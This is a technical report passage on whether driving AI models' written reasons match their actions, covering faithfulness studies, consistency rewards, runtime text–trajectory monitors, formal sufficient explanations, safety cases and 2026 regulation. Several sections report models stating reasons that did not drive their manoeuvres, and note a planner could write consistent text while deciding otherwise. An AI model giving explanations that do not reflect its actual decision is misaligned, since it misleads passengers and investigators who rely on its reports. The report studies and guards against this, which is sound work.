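A model that stops mentioning an object once it is erased from the scene can still invent others. Yu and colleagues judged 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's sentences and found 50 unreliable, 43 of them because a claim about the scene was false or unsupported. Of the sentences about lane keeping, 61 of 75 were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 about lane changes. In Nguyen and colleagues' scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, the Alpamayo models invented something in 17% to 21% of their texts and ORION in 50% to 72%.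 Close to a red light, ORION got the colour right only 54% of the time when it mentioned the light.

A model can describe a scene correctly and still name the wrong cause of the car's behavior. In an example from *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a car is moving because the light is green. A pedestrian standing beside a crosswalk doesn't affect it yet but could by stepping out, and a parked car is irrelevant. On 7,285 questions about such differences, the best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly and four did worse than random guessing. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points below the general-purpose models they were built from, so training a model to drive may weaken its ability to identify what affects the car.

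Chembu and colleagues also described changed scenes to the driving models and compared the models' new trajectories with reference ones. Models that answered the questions better didn't adapt their trajectories better. However, the researchers tested only about ten models, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. An AI agent produced the reference trajectories, though automatic checks confirmed that they were physically possible.

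### How reasoning can help without being faithful

NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a model that outputs only trajectories, and left the road 35% less often in closed-loop simulation. These results are good evidence that reasoning helps the model drive, but they don't show that the reason it states in a particular scene caused the manoeuvre.

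The benefit of written reasoning may come from training. Training a model to write "slow down because the pedestrian is crossing" thousands of times can lead it to develop internal features for crossing pedestrians, and the action head can use those features regardless of what the model finally writes. Tang and colleagues describe systems that learn from written reasoning and later drive while writing less of it or none.

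Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of an Alpamayo model, before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 samples. The later version often predicted better trajectories even when its text was no better or was worse. A developer therefore can't assume that better driving scores mean better explanations.

### Rewarding consistent reasons

To improve the reasoning directly, Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio. Their planner writes a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then outputs waypoints. Pinocchio estimates the probability that each of five pairs is consistent:

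- image and scene description
- scene description and justification
- justification and manoeuvre
- manoeuvre and waypoints
- justification and waypoints

The last check catches a planner that writes a good justification, follows it with an unrelated manoeuvre and then carries out the manoeuvre. During reinforcement learning, the planner receives

reward = −(trajectory error) + sum of log(probability) over the five pairs

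plus a term for keeping to the required format. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is −0.5. If one of them drops to 0.1, it is −2.7, so a single contradiction is costly.

They trained on American roads and tested on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany:

| Reinforcement learning | Trajectory error | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate trajectories only | 4.17 | 43.4% |
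| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reward using Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Compared with training for accurate trajectories alone, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 points but also increased trajectory error by nearly 4%. That trade-off seems reasonable, although the improved planner's justification still matched its waypoints only 71% of the time. Pinocchio improved consistency by just 3.9 points more than the reward for expert-like reasoning, which gave better scene descriptions.

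The consistency scores are also somewhat circular because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the examples that Pinocchio learned from and graded the final planners. On a sample of 100 texts, Gemini agreed with most human judges in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair.

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations, so they added fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars to 66 scenes. Their planner gave an appropriate explanation and a matching trajectory in only 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They report this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three and could easily be chance.

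Their own theory also implies a limit on what the reward can achieve. They prove that a faithful model must produce consistent text, but consistent text does not prove that a model is faithful. A planner can learn to write five consistent statements and still compute its waypoints directly from the images, and ruling this out requires an intervention.

### Making the decision binding

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) changes how the model's decision reaches the planner by sending it as a code with a fixed meaning. The model chooses to stop, slow, keep its speed or accelerate, and adds a target, such as a stopping distance. A simple rule converts any planned trajectory back into a decision. A final speed below 0.5 m/s means "stop", a speed change of more than 1 m/s means "slow" or "accelerate", and anything else means "keep".

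Recorded driving contains only one action per scene, so a planner can learn to copy that action without using the stated decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore created a trajectory for every safe and legal decision in each scene. A planner trained on the same image with both "slow" and "keep" must use the decision to get both right. Without these extra trajectories, the stated decision contradicted the plan in 25% of frames, compared with 2% when they were included.

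In the simulator, the full system's decision contradicted its plan in 1.8% of frames. The rate was 83.5% for MindDrive, an earlier model that uses its decision to choose among ready-made trajectories. The 1.8% comes from only ten routes, but the gap was similar on recorded frames, where the rates were 0.4% and 66.4%. When MindDrive's text and plan disagreed on those recorded frames, the text was wrong far more often than the plan.

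Zhang and colleagues also forced the decision to a different value, which gives stronger evidence than agreement alone. *Commit2Drive*'s new trajectory followed the forced decision in at least 99% of frames, while MindDrive's did so in 27% to 30%. *Commit2Drive* also drove no worse, scoring 78.5 out of 100, against 73.2 for MindDrive when run on the same computer and 78.0 in MindDrive's original results.

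Even so, the car's motion over the next three seconds differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames. The car replans repeatedly, so it may announce a stop, begin to brake and switch to a new plan half a second later. A passenger who hears the decision compares it with the car's motion rather than with a plan it has already replaced.

The binding part is also only a decision about speed. If the model's output gives a pedestrian as the reason for slowing, the design ensures that the plan slows the car, but not that the pedestrian was the reason. To check that, engineers would still have to erase the pedestrian from the input and see whether the decision changes.

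### Checking each plan while driving

If training can't guarantee a match, a separate program could compare the text with the trajectory before the car moves. Yu and colleagues tested such monitors on Alpamayo-1.5. They asked a language model to score how well the sentence matched the waypoints. Their best version also gave the language model each waypoint's distance from the lane centre, taken from a detailed map, so that it wouldn't mistake a bend for a lane change.

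Among the 100 pairs with reliable text, people had found 26 mismatches. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor caught 21 of them and raised 4 false alarms. Without the lane information, it caught 18 and raised 15 false alarms. Some remaining errors came from missing information about other road users. A car's speed alone isn't enough to judge whether it is keeping its distance.

Inconsistent trajectories were unsafe more often than consistent ones, at seven of 26 compared with two of 74. The monitor flagged all seven, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe trajectories. Because the car produces ten plans per second, that many false alarms would make it stop or hand over control constantly unless another check filtered them. On a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from unusual scenes, Opus flagged seven.

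The test also excluded the one-third of sentences that people had judged unreliable, and no one can screen sentences that way while a car is driving. If the model wrongly states that a lane is clear and then steers into it, the text and the trajectory still agree. Eight of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the original collection came with unreliable text, so a developer would need a second monitor to compare the text with the scene.

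### What explanations do to people in the car

Experiments with people usually use scripted explanations so that researchers can change the words without changing the driving. In an early study, *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo and colleagues put 64 people in a simulator with a car that could brake by itself. People drove poorly when messages only announced the action, such as "car is braking". They preferred messages that gave the reason, such as "obstacle ahead", and drove better with them. They drove most safely when they heard both, but also had more negative feelings, so people don't necessarily prefer the safest explanation.

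In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), Du and colleagues found that 32 participants trusted an automated car more when it explained an action beforehand than afterwards. They found no difference in anxiety or mental workload, though workload may depend on the task. In *Learning Racing from an AI Coach* (2024), Kaufman and colleagues used an automated driving coach to teach 41 people to drive on a racetrack, and attributed some of the differences between types of explanation to information overload.

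Lars Kunze's group at Oxford tested 39 passengers in a simulator. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that specific explanations affected how much passengers wanted to take control, while vague ones did not. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), the group found that passengers felt safer with specific explanations when the car perceived its surroundings well. Specific explanations that revealed perception errors made passengers more anxious, but vague explanations that hid the errors also made them feel less safe. These studies measured what passengers felt and wanted, which may not predict how quickly or well they would take over in an emergency.

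Kaufman and colleagues tested the effect of wrong explanations on 232 participants in *What Did My Car Say?* (2024). Errors in the explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and more likely to want control, especially when the error was serious or the situation looked dangerous. People also rated the car's driving as worse, although it drove the same way whether the explanations were right or wrong.

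That reaction offers some protection when a passenger can see that the explanation is wrong, but not when the explanation cites a pedestrian who is there and the car is actually braking because of the painted crosswalk. An experiment could test this danger by giving participants such explanations over several drives, then measuring how long they take to brake when someone crosses where there are no markings.

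## Explanations that come with a proof

Editing an image or a sentence can expose a false explanation, but each edit tests only one change. A robustness verifier can check every change within a stated range. Researchers use this to find a set of input features, such as pixels, that is provably enough to keep the output the same. They call it a sufficient (or abductive) explanation:

S is sufficient if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ that matches x on the features in S and stays within the allowed range on the others

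This is a robustness certificate whose perturbation set leaves the features in S alone.

Suppose a car brakes whenever the score

x1 + 0.2·x2 + 0.1·x3 − 0.5

is positive. Each feature can vary from 0 to 1, and all three are currently 1. If x1 stays at 1 and the other two vary freely, the lowest score is 0.5, so x1 alone is sufficient. If x2 and x3 stay at 1 and x1 varies, the score can fall to −0.2, so x2 and x3 together are not. If x1 represents a painted crosswalk and x2 a pedestrian, the proof shows that the car would brake at this crosswalk even with nobody on it.

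The set of all features is always sufficient, but it explains nothing. Researchers therefore look for a minimal set, which stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed.

### One pixel at a time

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) builds such a set for images. Its program starts with every pixel fixed. For each pixel in turn, it uses a verifier to check whether the label could change if this pixel and all those already freed vary by up to ε. If the verifier proves that it can't, the program frees the pixel. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the pixel stays fixed, and the program saves the counterexample as an image that shows how the label could change. The pixels still fixed at the end form the explanation.

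For the braking score, the program might try freeing x3, x2 and x1 in that order. The lowest possible score is 0.7 with x3 free and 0.5 with x2 free as well. Freeing x1 too would lower it to −0.5, so x1 stays fixed.

The order in which the program tries the features can change the result. For example, if the score is x1 + 0.6·x2 + 0.6·x3 − 0.9 and all features are again at 1, a program that tries x1 first can free it but then has to keep both x2 and x3. If it tries x3 and x2 first, it can free both and keeps only x1. Both results are minimal, but the second keeps one feature instead of two.

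VeriX therefore starts with the pixels that seem to matter least. To find them, it changes one pixel at a time, for example by setting it to zero, and ranks the pixels by how far the network's confidence falls, which gives a simple occlusion map. A poor ranking can make the explanation larger but not false, because the verifier checks every step. If the verifier times out on a pixel, VeriX keeps that pixel fixed, so the explanation is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

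### Traffic signs and taxiways

Wu and colleagues' main traffic-sign network had only 20 ReLUs and labelled ten kinds of German sign with 94% accuracy. With ε at 0.5% of the brightness range, about one step on the 0–255 scale, the average explanation contained 357 of the 1,024 pixels and took 14 minutes to compute. In the published examples, the fixed pixels were mostly inside the sign, such as the arrow of "keep right". For "road work" and "no passing", they included the white area around the dark symbol.

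The researchers compared VeriX with Anchors, a popular method that selects segments of an image and uses sampling to check whether they are sufficient. They placed each Anchors explanation over up to 1,000 other images, and only 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations kept their label every time. They list VeriX as 100% robust, but that figure refers to its proof for changes of 0.5%, not to new backgrounds. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. They found Anchors' explanations sufficient for only 17% of traffic-sign images, and explanations from SIS, another sampling method, sufficient for 6%.

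Wu and colleagues also tested a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway. Because the output is a number, "the same output" here means the estimate changes by no more than a chosen amount. The explanations included the painted lines, as expected, but also bare tarmac at the bottom of the image, which a person judging by appearance might have called a mistake. The researchers suggest that the network has to detect where the centreline is absent as well as where it is present.

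### Faster searches and larger networks

VeriX+, described in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), tries to free pixels in batches and splits a batch when the check fails. Bassan and colleagues instead shrink the network by merging neurons that behave alike. The small network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output, so any set of pixels sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the small network is too imprecise to show whether a pixel can be freed, the program splits some of the merged neurons again. On traffic signs, this method cut the average time from 6.5 hours to 2.8.

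*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) introduces FaVeX, which saves computation by reusing branches from earlier verifier queries and looking for each new counterexample close to where the last search ended. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, FaVeX took 30 seconds on average, compared with 477 seconds with batching alone.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees several inputs at once if the total amount they could lower the score is less than the margin. In the first braking example, the score is 0.8, and freeing x3, x2 or x1 can lower it by at most 0.1, 0.2 or 1 respectively. The program can free x3 and x2 in one step because together they can lower the score by at most 0.3. For a real network, these limits come from linear bounds like those of CROWN. The program has to add them up because two pixels that can't change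 the label individually may change it together.

On one small traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations averaged 322 pixels and took 7 seconds, compared with 338 pixels and 185 seconds for VeriX+. On another, FAME's explanations were slightly larger (333 pixels, compared with 313 for VeriX+).

The networks and times vary widely, and the experiments ran on different machines:

| Method | Images | ReLUs | ε, share of brightness range | Average time per image |
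|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | Traffic signs | 20 | 0.5% | 14 minutes |
| VeriX with linear bounds only | Traffic signs | 106,416 | 3% | 2.4 hours |
| FAME | Traffic signs | 20 | 1% | 7 seconds |
| FaVeX | Traffic signs | 100 | 10% | 30 seconds |
| FaVeX with an "unknown" group | CIFAR-10 | about 230,000 | 6% | 1.8 hours |

The last row covers only three images. On those images, a standard search took seven hours and left 731 of 1,024 pixels fixed, without finding a counterexample for any of them. The verifier had failed to settle those pixels, so the explanation may be far larger than necessary. De Palma and colleagues put unsettled pixels in a separate "unknown" group and let them vary too when searching for later counterexamples. This left 467 pixels with a counterexample and 266 unknown, so an engineer can see which pixels provably matter.

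Boumazouza and colleagues also tested FAME on a residual network with five convolutional layers, using CIFAR-10 images, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main search took 32 minutes per image and freed 476 of 1,024 pixels on average. The full procedure adds a step that can only free more pixels, yet its reported average is 241, so the two averages presumably cover different images. By either average, more than half of the image remains in the explanation.

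A 640 × 640 camera image has 400 times as many pixels as these images. With linear bounds, VeriX needed about 8.5 seconds per query on its large traffic-sign network. At that speed, trying every pixel of the camera image would take about 40 days, and each query would probably take longer too. If such a method could handle the network at all, it might be useful for investigating a crash, but it would be too slow to explain decisions while the car is driving.

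### Checking one dangerous confusion

Some misclassifications are more dangerous than others. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2026) gives the example of a stop sign that a network is most likely to confuse with "no passing", although reading it as "60 km/h" would be much more dangerous. The paper's program, ViTaX, lets the user choose the dangerous label. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between "stop" and "60 km/h", then finds how many of the top-ranked pixels can vary by ε at the same time without the network scoring "60 km/h" above "stop". Finding this number by binary search takes about ten queries for 1,024 pixels.

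Unlike in VeriX, the highlighted pixels vary and all the others stay fixed. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover sensor noise, which affects the whole image. Wang and colleagues' condition compares only two scores, so a third label could still have the highest score, even though they describe the "stop" label as persisting.

### Heat maps with a stability guarantee

Other researchers prove that an attribution map itself can't change much when the input changes slightly. A plain gradient map of a ReLU network has no such guarantee, because the network's gradient can jump when a ReLU switches on.

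Averaging the map over many noisy copies of the input smooths out these jumps. If every importance score lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, an averaged score can change by at most about 0.4/σ (its Lipschitz constant) times the ℓ2 distance that the input moves. With σ = 0.25, moving the input by 0.1 can change an averaged score by at most 0.16.

*Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses uniform noise instead. When the input moves slightly, the old and new noise regions still overlap, so the two averages share most of their possible samples. For a single number with noise of up to 0.1 either way, a shift of 0.01 leaves a 95% overlap. The same shift leaves less overlap when there are more pixels, so large images are a problem for this method too.

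*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats the map as a segmentation, labeling each pixel, for example, as "important" or "unimportant". A vote across the noisy copies decides each pixel's label. If a pixel is important in at least 99% of noisy maps and σ is 0.25, the usual smoothing formula certifies its label for any change to the image with an ℓ2 norm below 0.58.

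These guarantees protect against an attacker who tries to alter the explanation by making small changes to the image. They don't show that the map is faithful. A program that traces the edges in an image without running the driving network could get the same kind of certificate. If a network brakes for painted crosswalks but its map highlights the pedestrian, a certificate only guarantees that the map will keep highlighting the pedestrian. Smoothing can also make a map less faithful. In the earlier network with two ReLUs, the slopes jump from 1 and −1 to 0 and −2. Close to the jump, the averaged slopes are about 0.5 and −1.5, which are wrong on both sides.

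### How much does a sufficient set explain?

A sufficient set can't be wrong about the output in this way, because the proof is about the network's own output. But an input can have several minimal sets. If a pedestrian and a crosswalk are each enough to make the car brake, VeriX will return only one of them, depending on the order in which it tries the pixels, and the engineer won't learn about the other.

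Wu and colleagues suggest using an explanation's size as a rough guide to how far to trust it. Size is a weak guide, because both sets have a valid proof and the more misleading one could be smaller. Finding the smallest set also usually takes too much computation. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) considers networks that add up a separate contribution from each feature. For a single score, the smallest possible set can be found by freeing features in order, starting with those that can move the score least towards a different decision, but driving networks are rarely so simple.

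Hundreds of scattered pixels may also mean little to a person. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses named concepts instead. The method erases concepts from a network's internal values and looks for every minimal set of concepts that preserves the label when the others are erased. For some images of ships, "harbour" alone was enough, and for some images of deer, "forest" was. Both results suggest that the network relied on the background.

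They use networks as large as VGG19, but their guarantee is weaker. Twenty concepts give about a million combinations to check. To avoid checking them all, they assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the original label to a different one. They support this assumption with experiments, not a proof, and erasing one concept can also affect others.

The most serious objection is that these explanations depend on how far the features are allowed to vary. In the first braking example, if every feature can only vary between 0.5 and 1, the score never falls below 0.15, so the empty set is sufficient, even though removing the crosswalk would stop the car from braking. Wu and colleagues found the same effect with a handwritten zero, for which no pixel had to stay fixed when ε was 1%. Their traffic-sign explanations used an even smaller ε. A "free" pixel in those explanations can change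 by about one brightness step without changing the label, but the network may still use the object it belongs to.

Wu and colleagues compute explanations for several values of ε and colour each pixel by how much it can vary. Letting pixels vary over their full range would come closer to testing what happens if an object disappears, but most of the resulting images would look like nothing a camera records. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) raises this problem and proposes training a network to output its own small sufficient set. Training doesn't prove that the set is sufficient, but a verifier would have to check only that set instead of searching for a set pixel by pixel.

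Planners that receive a list of objects would avoid several of these difficulties, because they have far fewer inputs, each of which a person can understand. An engineer could try to prove that a planner brakes as long as one pedestrian's position and speed stay the same, even if every other object is up to 2 m from its measured position. The proof would show why the planner brakes for the objects it receives, but not whether the detector found the right objects.

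## What safety standards and regulators accept as evidence

A proof about the planner doesn't cover the detector or the brakes, so whoever approves the vehicle needs an argument that connects all of these parts. Engineers set out that argument in a safety case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasons the evidence is enough. Robustness certificates and explanations can both serve as evidence.

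### A safety case for a pedestrian in the lane

Suppose a shuttle drives at up to 10 m/s in dry daylight, and its developer claims that it stops for any pedestrian standing in its lane. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², it needs 13.3 m to stop from top speed. The developer has 500 recordings of pedestrians 15 to 25 m ahead. For each recording, the developer has a PAC guarantee, with 98% confidence, that the detector misses the pedestrian in at most 2% of noisy images. The developer also edits some recordings to find out what makes the shuttle brake.

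| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumptions that need other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds the pedestrian despite camera noise | PAC guarantees for the recordings | A1: the real camera's noise matches the test noise. A2: the shuttle runs the tested weights |
| It also finds pedestrians in other scenes | The choice of recordings | A3: the recordings represent the streets the shuttle will use |
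| The shuttle keeps track of the pedestrian until it stops | Tests of the tracker | A4: misses don't persist from frame to frame |
| It brakes because of the pedestrian | It still brakes with the crosswalk paint erased, but not with the pedestrian erased | A5: the edits changed nothing else that matters. A6: the planner uses the same cue in scenes nobody edited |
| It stops within 13.3 m | Brake tests | A7: the road is dry and the brakes are in good condition |

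Even the first row needs a correction, because it involves 500 guarantees. If each has a 2% chance of being wrong, about ten could be wrong. To be 98% confident in all of them at once, the developer needs 99.996% confidence in each. This is easy to fix with the simplest test, which accepts a recording only if the detector never misses, because the number of noisy images needed per recording rises only from 194 to 502.

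A3 is much harder to support. Even if all 500 recordings pass and are a random sample of real encounters, the developer can be 95% confident only that no more than 0.6% of encounters, or 6,000 per million, would fail the same test. Assuming that all 500 pass is also optimistic, since Liu and colleagues' method left many objects uncertified even with very mild noise.

The edited images test whether the shuttle brakes for painted crosswalks instead of pedestrians, a danger the noise test can't detect. A driving model's statement that mentions the pedestrian would be weaker evidence, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones behind its decision.

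### What four standards leave open

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm caused by a system that works as designed, for example when a detector misses a pedestrian in glare even though its hardware and code have no fault. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures, set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and show that the vehicle meets them, but they can choose their own methods. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) noted that existing standards gave no specific guidance for designing AI functions and didn't define acceptance criteria for them.

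ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, covers an AI component from its requirements and training data to its monitoring on the road. It includes an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the component. Developers may have to consider robustness and explainability, among other properties, but the document doesn't set a minimum certified accuracy or prescribe a verifier.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the standard closest to the robustness proofs described in this report. It covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks in any industry are robust. One of its criteria, relevance, concerns how much each input contributes to the output, which is close to an explanation of the output. But the user decides how large the perturbation set should be, so a carmaker could follow the standard and certify robustness only to brightness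 changes of a single step.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases. It lists topics that a safety case must cover, including machine learning, and requires an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark and no required number of test miles.

None of the four requires a carmaker to obtain a robustness certificate or build a car that explains its actions. An assessor can still reject a safety case because its argument about perception is weak, and a certificate might then help to strengthen that argument.

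### The UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules come in two versions with closely matching technical requirements but different legal force, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that the US, China and others can choose to write into national law. UN Regulation 185 is for places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals.

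Twelve parties, including China, the EU and the US, voted for the template on 24 June, and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) estimated that it would take effect in about a month, but on 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

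Both versions centre on the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft template, describes claims, arguments and evidence meant to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, credible simulations, track and road tests, and a process for reporting incidents after launch. The draft sets broad requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but it sets no numerical thresholds and mandates no particular technology. A manufacturer could therefore submit a robustness certificate as evidence, but the draft sets no minimum level of certified robustness.

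The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply that benchmark, and no approach is preferred over the others. Two companies could therefore use quite different benchmarks and both comply.

Regulators know that their provisions for assessment are incomplete. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, found requirements in Regulation 185 with no provisions for assessing them. An earlier proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, noted that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI.

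In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI by auditing a company's processes, including its data, testing and updates. This would avoid AI-specific product tests and reapproval of each updated model. The proposal makes sense for companies that update their software often, but the auditor would have to check that the company renews any robustness certificates after every update.

### The EU, Britain and the United States

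*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Its recitals describe criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks, and whether the validation results, especially those from simulation, are sound.

The EU AI Act of 2024, as adopted, exempts vehicles under the EU's type-approval regulations from nearly all of its direct duties. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include robustness, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, and enough transparency for users to interpret the system's output. A car's detector has to meet them only to the extent that the vehicle rules include them.

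Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself. As Mondaq explains, the vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or monitoring the road. A Statement of Safety Principles will guide authorisation, with the aim of ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Companies may have to collect and share safety information, and giving false or misleading information is an offence. The Act doesn't prescribe proofs or explanations of individual decisions.

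The British government published draft principles in June 2026 and plans the full set of regulations for late 2027, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026). The Wayve cars that began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026 still have safety drivers.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and there is no federal performance standard for automated driving. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that it was speeding up work on the first such standards. A three-year, $5 million consortium will gather data for them. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case among the possible chapters. NHTSA is accepting public comments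 on that guidance until July 2027. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles.

American law requires vehicle standards to be objective. A safety case fits this requirement poorly because an assessor has to judge it. A robustness certificate fits better in that anyone who repeats the calculation with the same network weights, the same images and a sound verifier should get the same answer. But the certificate would test only a component, while NHTSA is developing standards for how the vehicle performs.

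### How many miles are enough?

Driving records provide more direct evidence of safety. If deaths occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, that chance has to be at most 5%. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

n = −ln(0.05)/λ = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

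A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to drive the required distance without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same throughout, but companies keep changing their software.

Waymo had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, less than half of the 275 million miles without a death needed to show a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. Even with no deaths, 127 million miles would only show a death rate below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate.

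Less serious crashes are more common, so they give useful results much sooner. An opinion piece in Streetsblog cites an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. If human drivers have 20 such crashes in 10 million miles, robotaxis that were no safer would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of having six or fewer over the same distance. A reduction of that size is easy to detect, but fewer minor crashes don't guarantee fewer deaths.

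Near misses are more common than crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented tests of warning measures on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure reported was the gap to the vehicle ahead. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, it ranked the crash as more dangerous 88% of the time. However, the recordings are of human drivers, and robotaxis may crash in different ways.

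### What crash rates and certificates each leave out

A crash rate covers the whole vehicle in the real mix of streets, weather and behaviour, including problems nobody thought to put in a perturbation set. It tests assumptions A1 to A7 together, while a certificate depends on them being true. The 68% reduction is therefore better evidence that robotaxis are safe in ordinary traffic than any certificate described so far.

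However, an average crash rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a car is 50 times as dangerous in thick fog as in other conditions, and fog accounts for one mile in a thousand. The weakness then raises its overall crash rate by only about 5%, an increase that is hard to notice. A test or certificate covering a range of fog densities could reveal the weakness before the car carries passengers.

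Crash rates also can't show how a car would respond to an attack that nobody has tried yet, but a patch certificate covers every pattern of the assumed size. When a company changes the weights, both the crash record and the certificate apply only to the old version. Liu and colleagues needed between 43 and 147 seconds on average to verify a detector on a photograph, so engineers can repeat that check for each update, but they can't repeat 275 million miles of driving.

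Some problems appear in neither crash statistics nor robustness certificates. Streetsblog points out that crash statistics don't count vehicles that block emergency responders or pass school buses. A detector can have a valid certificate for every ambulance in the test set while the planner still stops the car in an ambulance's way. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that NHTSA sent a letter to the developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026, and Streetsblog reports that the agency warned that month of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders.

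*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the intergovernmental International Transport Forum (ITF), recommends mandatory reporting of safety-relevant incidents together with the distance driven and the environments involved. Ten crashes in fog could be a good or bad record, depending on how far the vehicles drove in those conditions.

### Should explanations be mandatory?

The ITF also recommends designing AI systems to explain how specific inputs led to specific decisions, so that known risks don't return. Balcombe (2023) illustrates the need for this with a hypothetical case in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone. There are no witnesses, so investigators must rely on the vehicle to learn what happened. Omeiza and Kunze's *Explainability* also connects explanations with accountability.

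In an October 2026 paper to UN regulators, Japan said that end-to-end systems offer limited insight into their decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that the root cause of a crash is hard to find. Japan proposed identifying the issues first, then discussing whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the rules.

The alternative is to judge a vehicle by what it does. The Streetsblog piece argues that regulators need evidence that the vehicle recognises situations outside its normal range, responds safely and lets authorised people intervene, but don't need to see every line of software. Regulators can test whether a vehicle does these things. This approach also avoids banning a system that crashes far less often than people do just because nobody can explain how it works.

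But outcomes are a poor basis for approving a new system, because a fleet must already be on the road to drive the hundreds of millions of miles needed to show a low death rate. Outcomes also don't explain individual crashes. If the vehicle hit Molly because it responds to painted crosswalks instead of pedestrians, a low death rate won't help engineers find the fault.

A rule that requires a car to give reasons for its decisions could make crash investigations worse. A driving model could generate an explanation that a parked van hid a pedestrian from view, and investigators might accept it because it sounds likely. Tests of vision-language-action (VLA) driving models give little reason to trust such explanations without checking them.

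It would be more useful to require companies to keep what investigators need to rerun the decision. Investigators could then erase the van from the images, or add crosswalk paint, and see whether the car would have braked. The draft UN template already requires a recorder for safety-related data, but a rerun also needs the original sensor data. Thirty seconds from six cameras, at ten frames per second and 640 × 640 pixels, takes up about 2.2 GB without compression, so storage is not a serious obstacle. The company would also have to keep the exact weights, the software version and any random seed, or the rerun might not reproduce the original decision.
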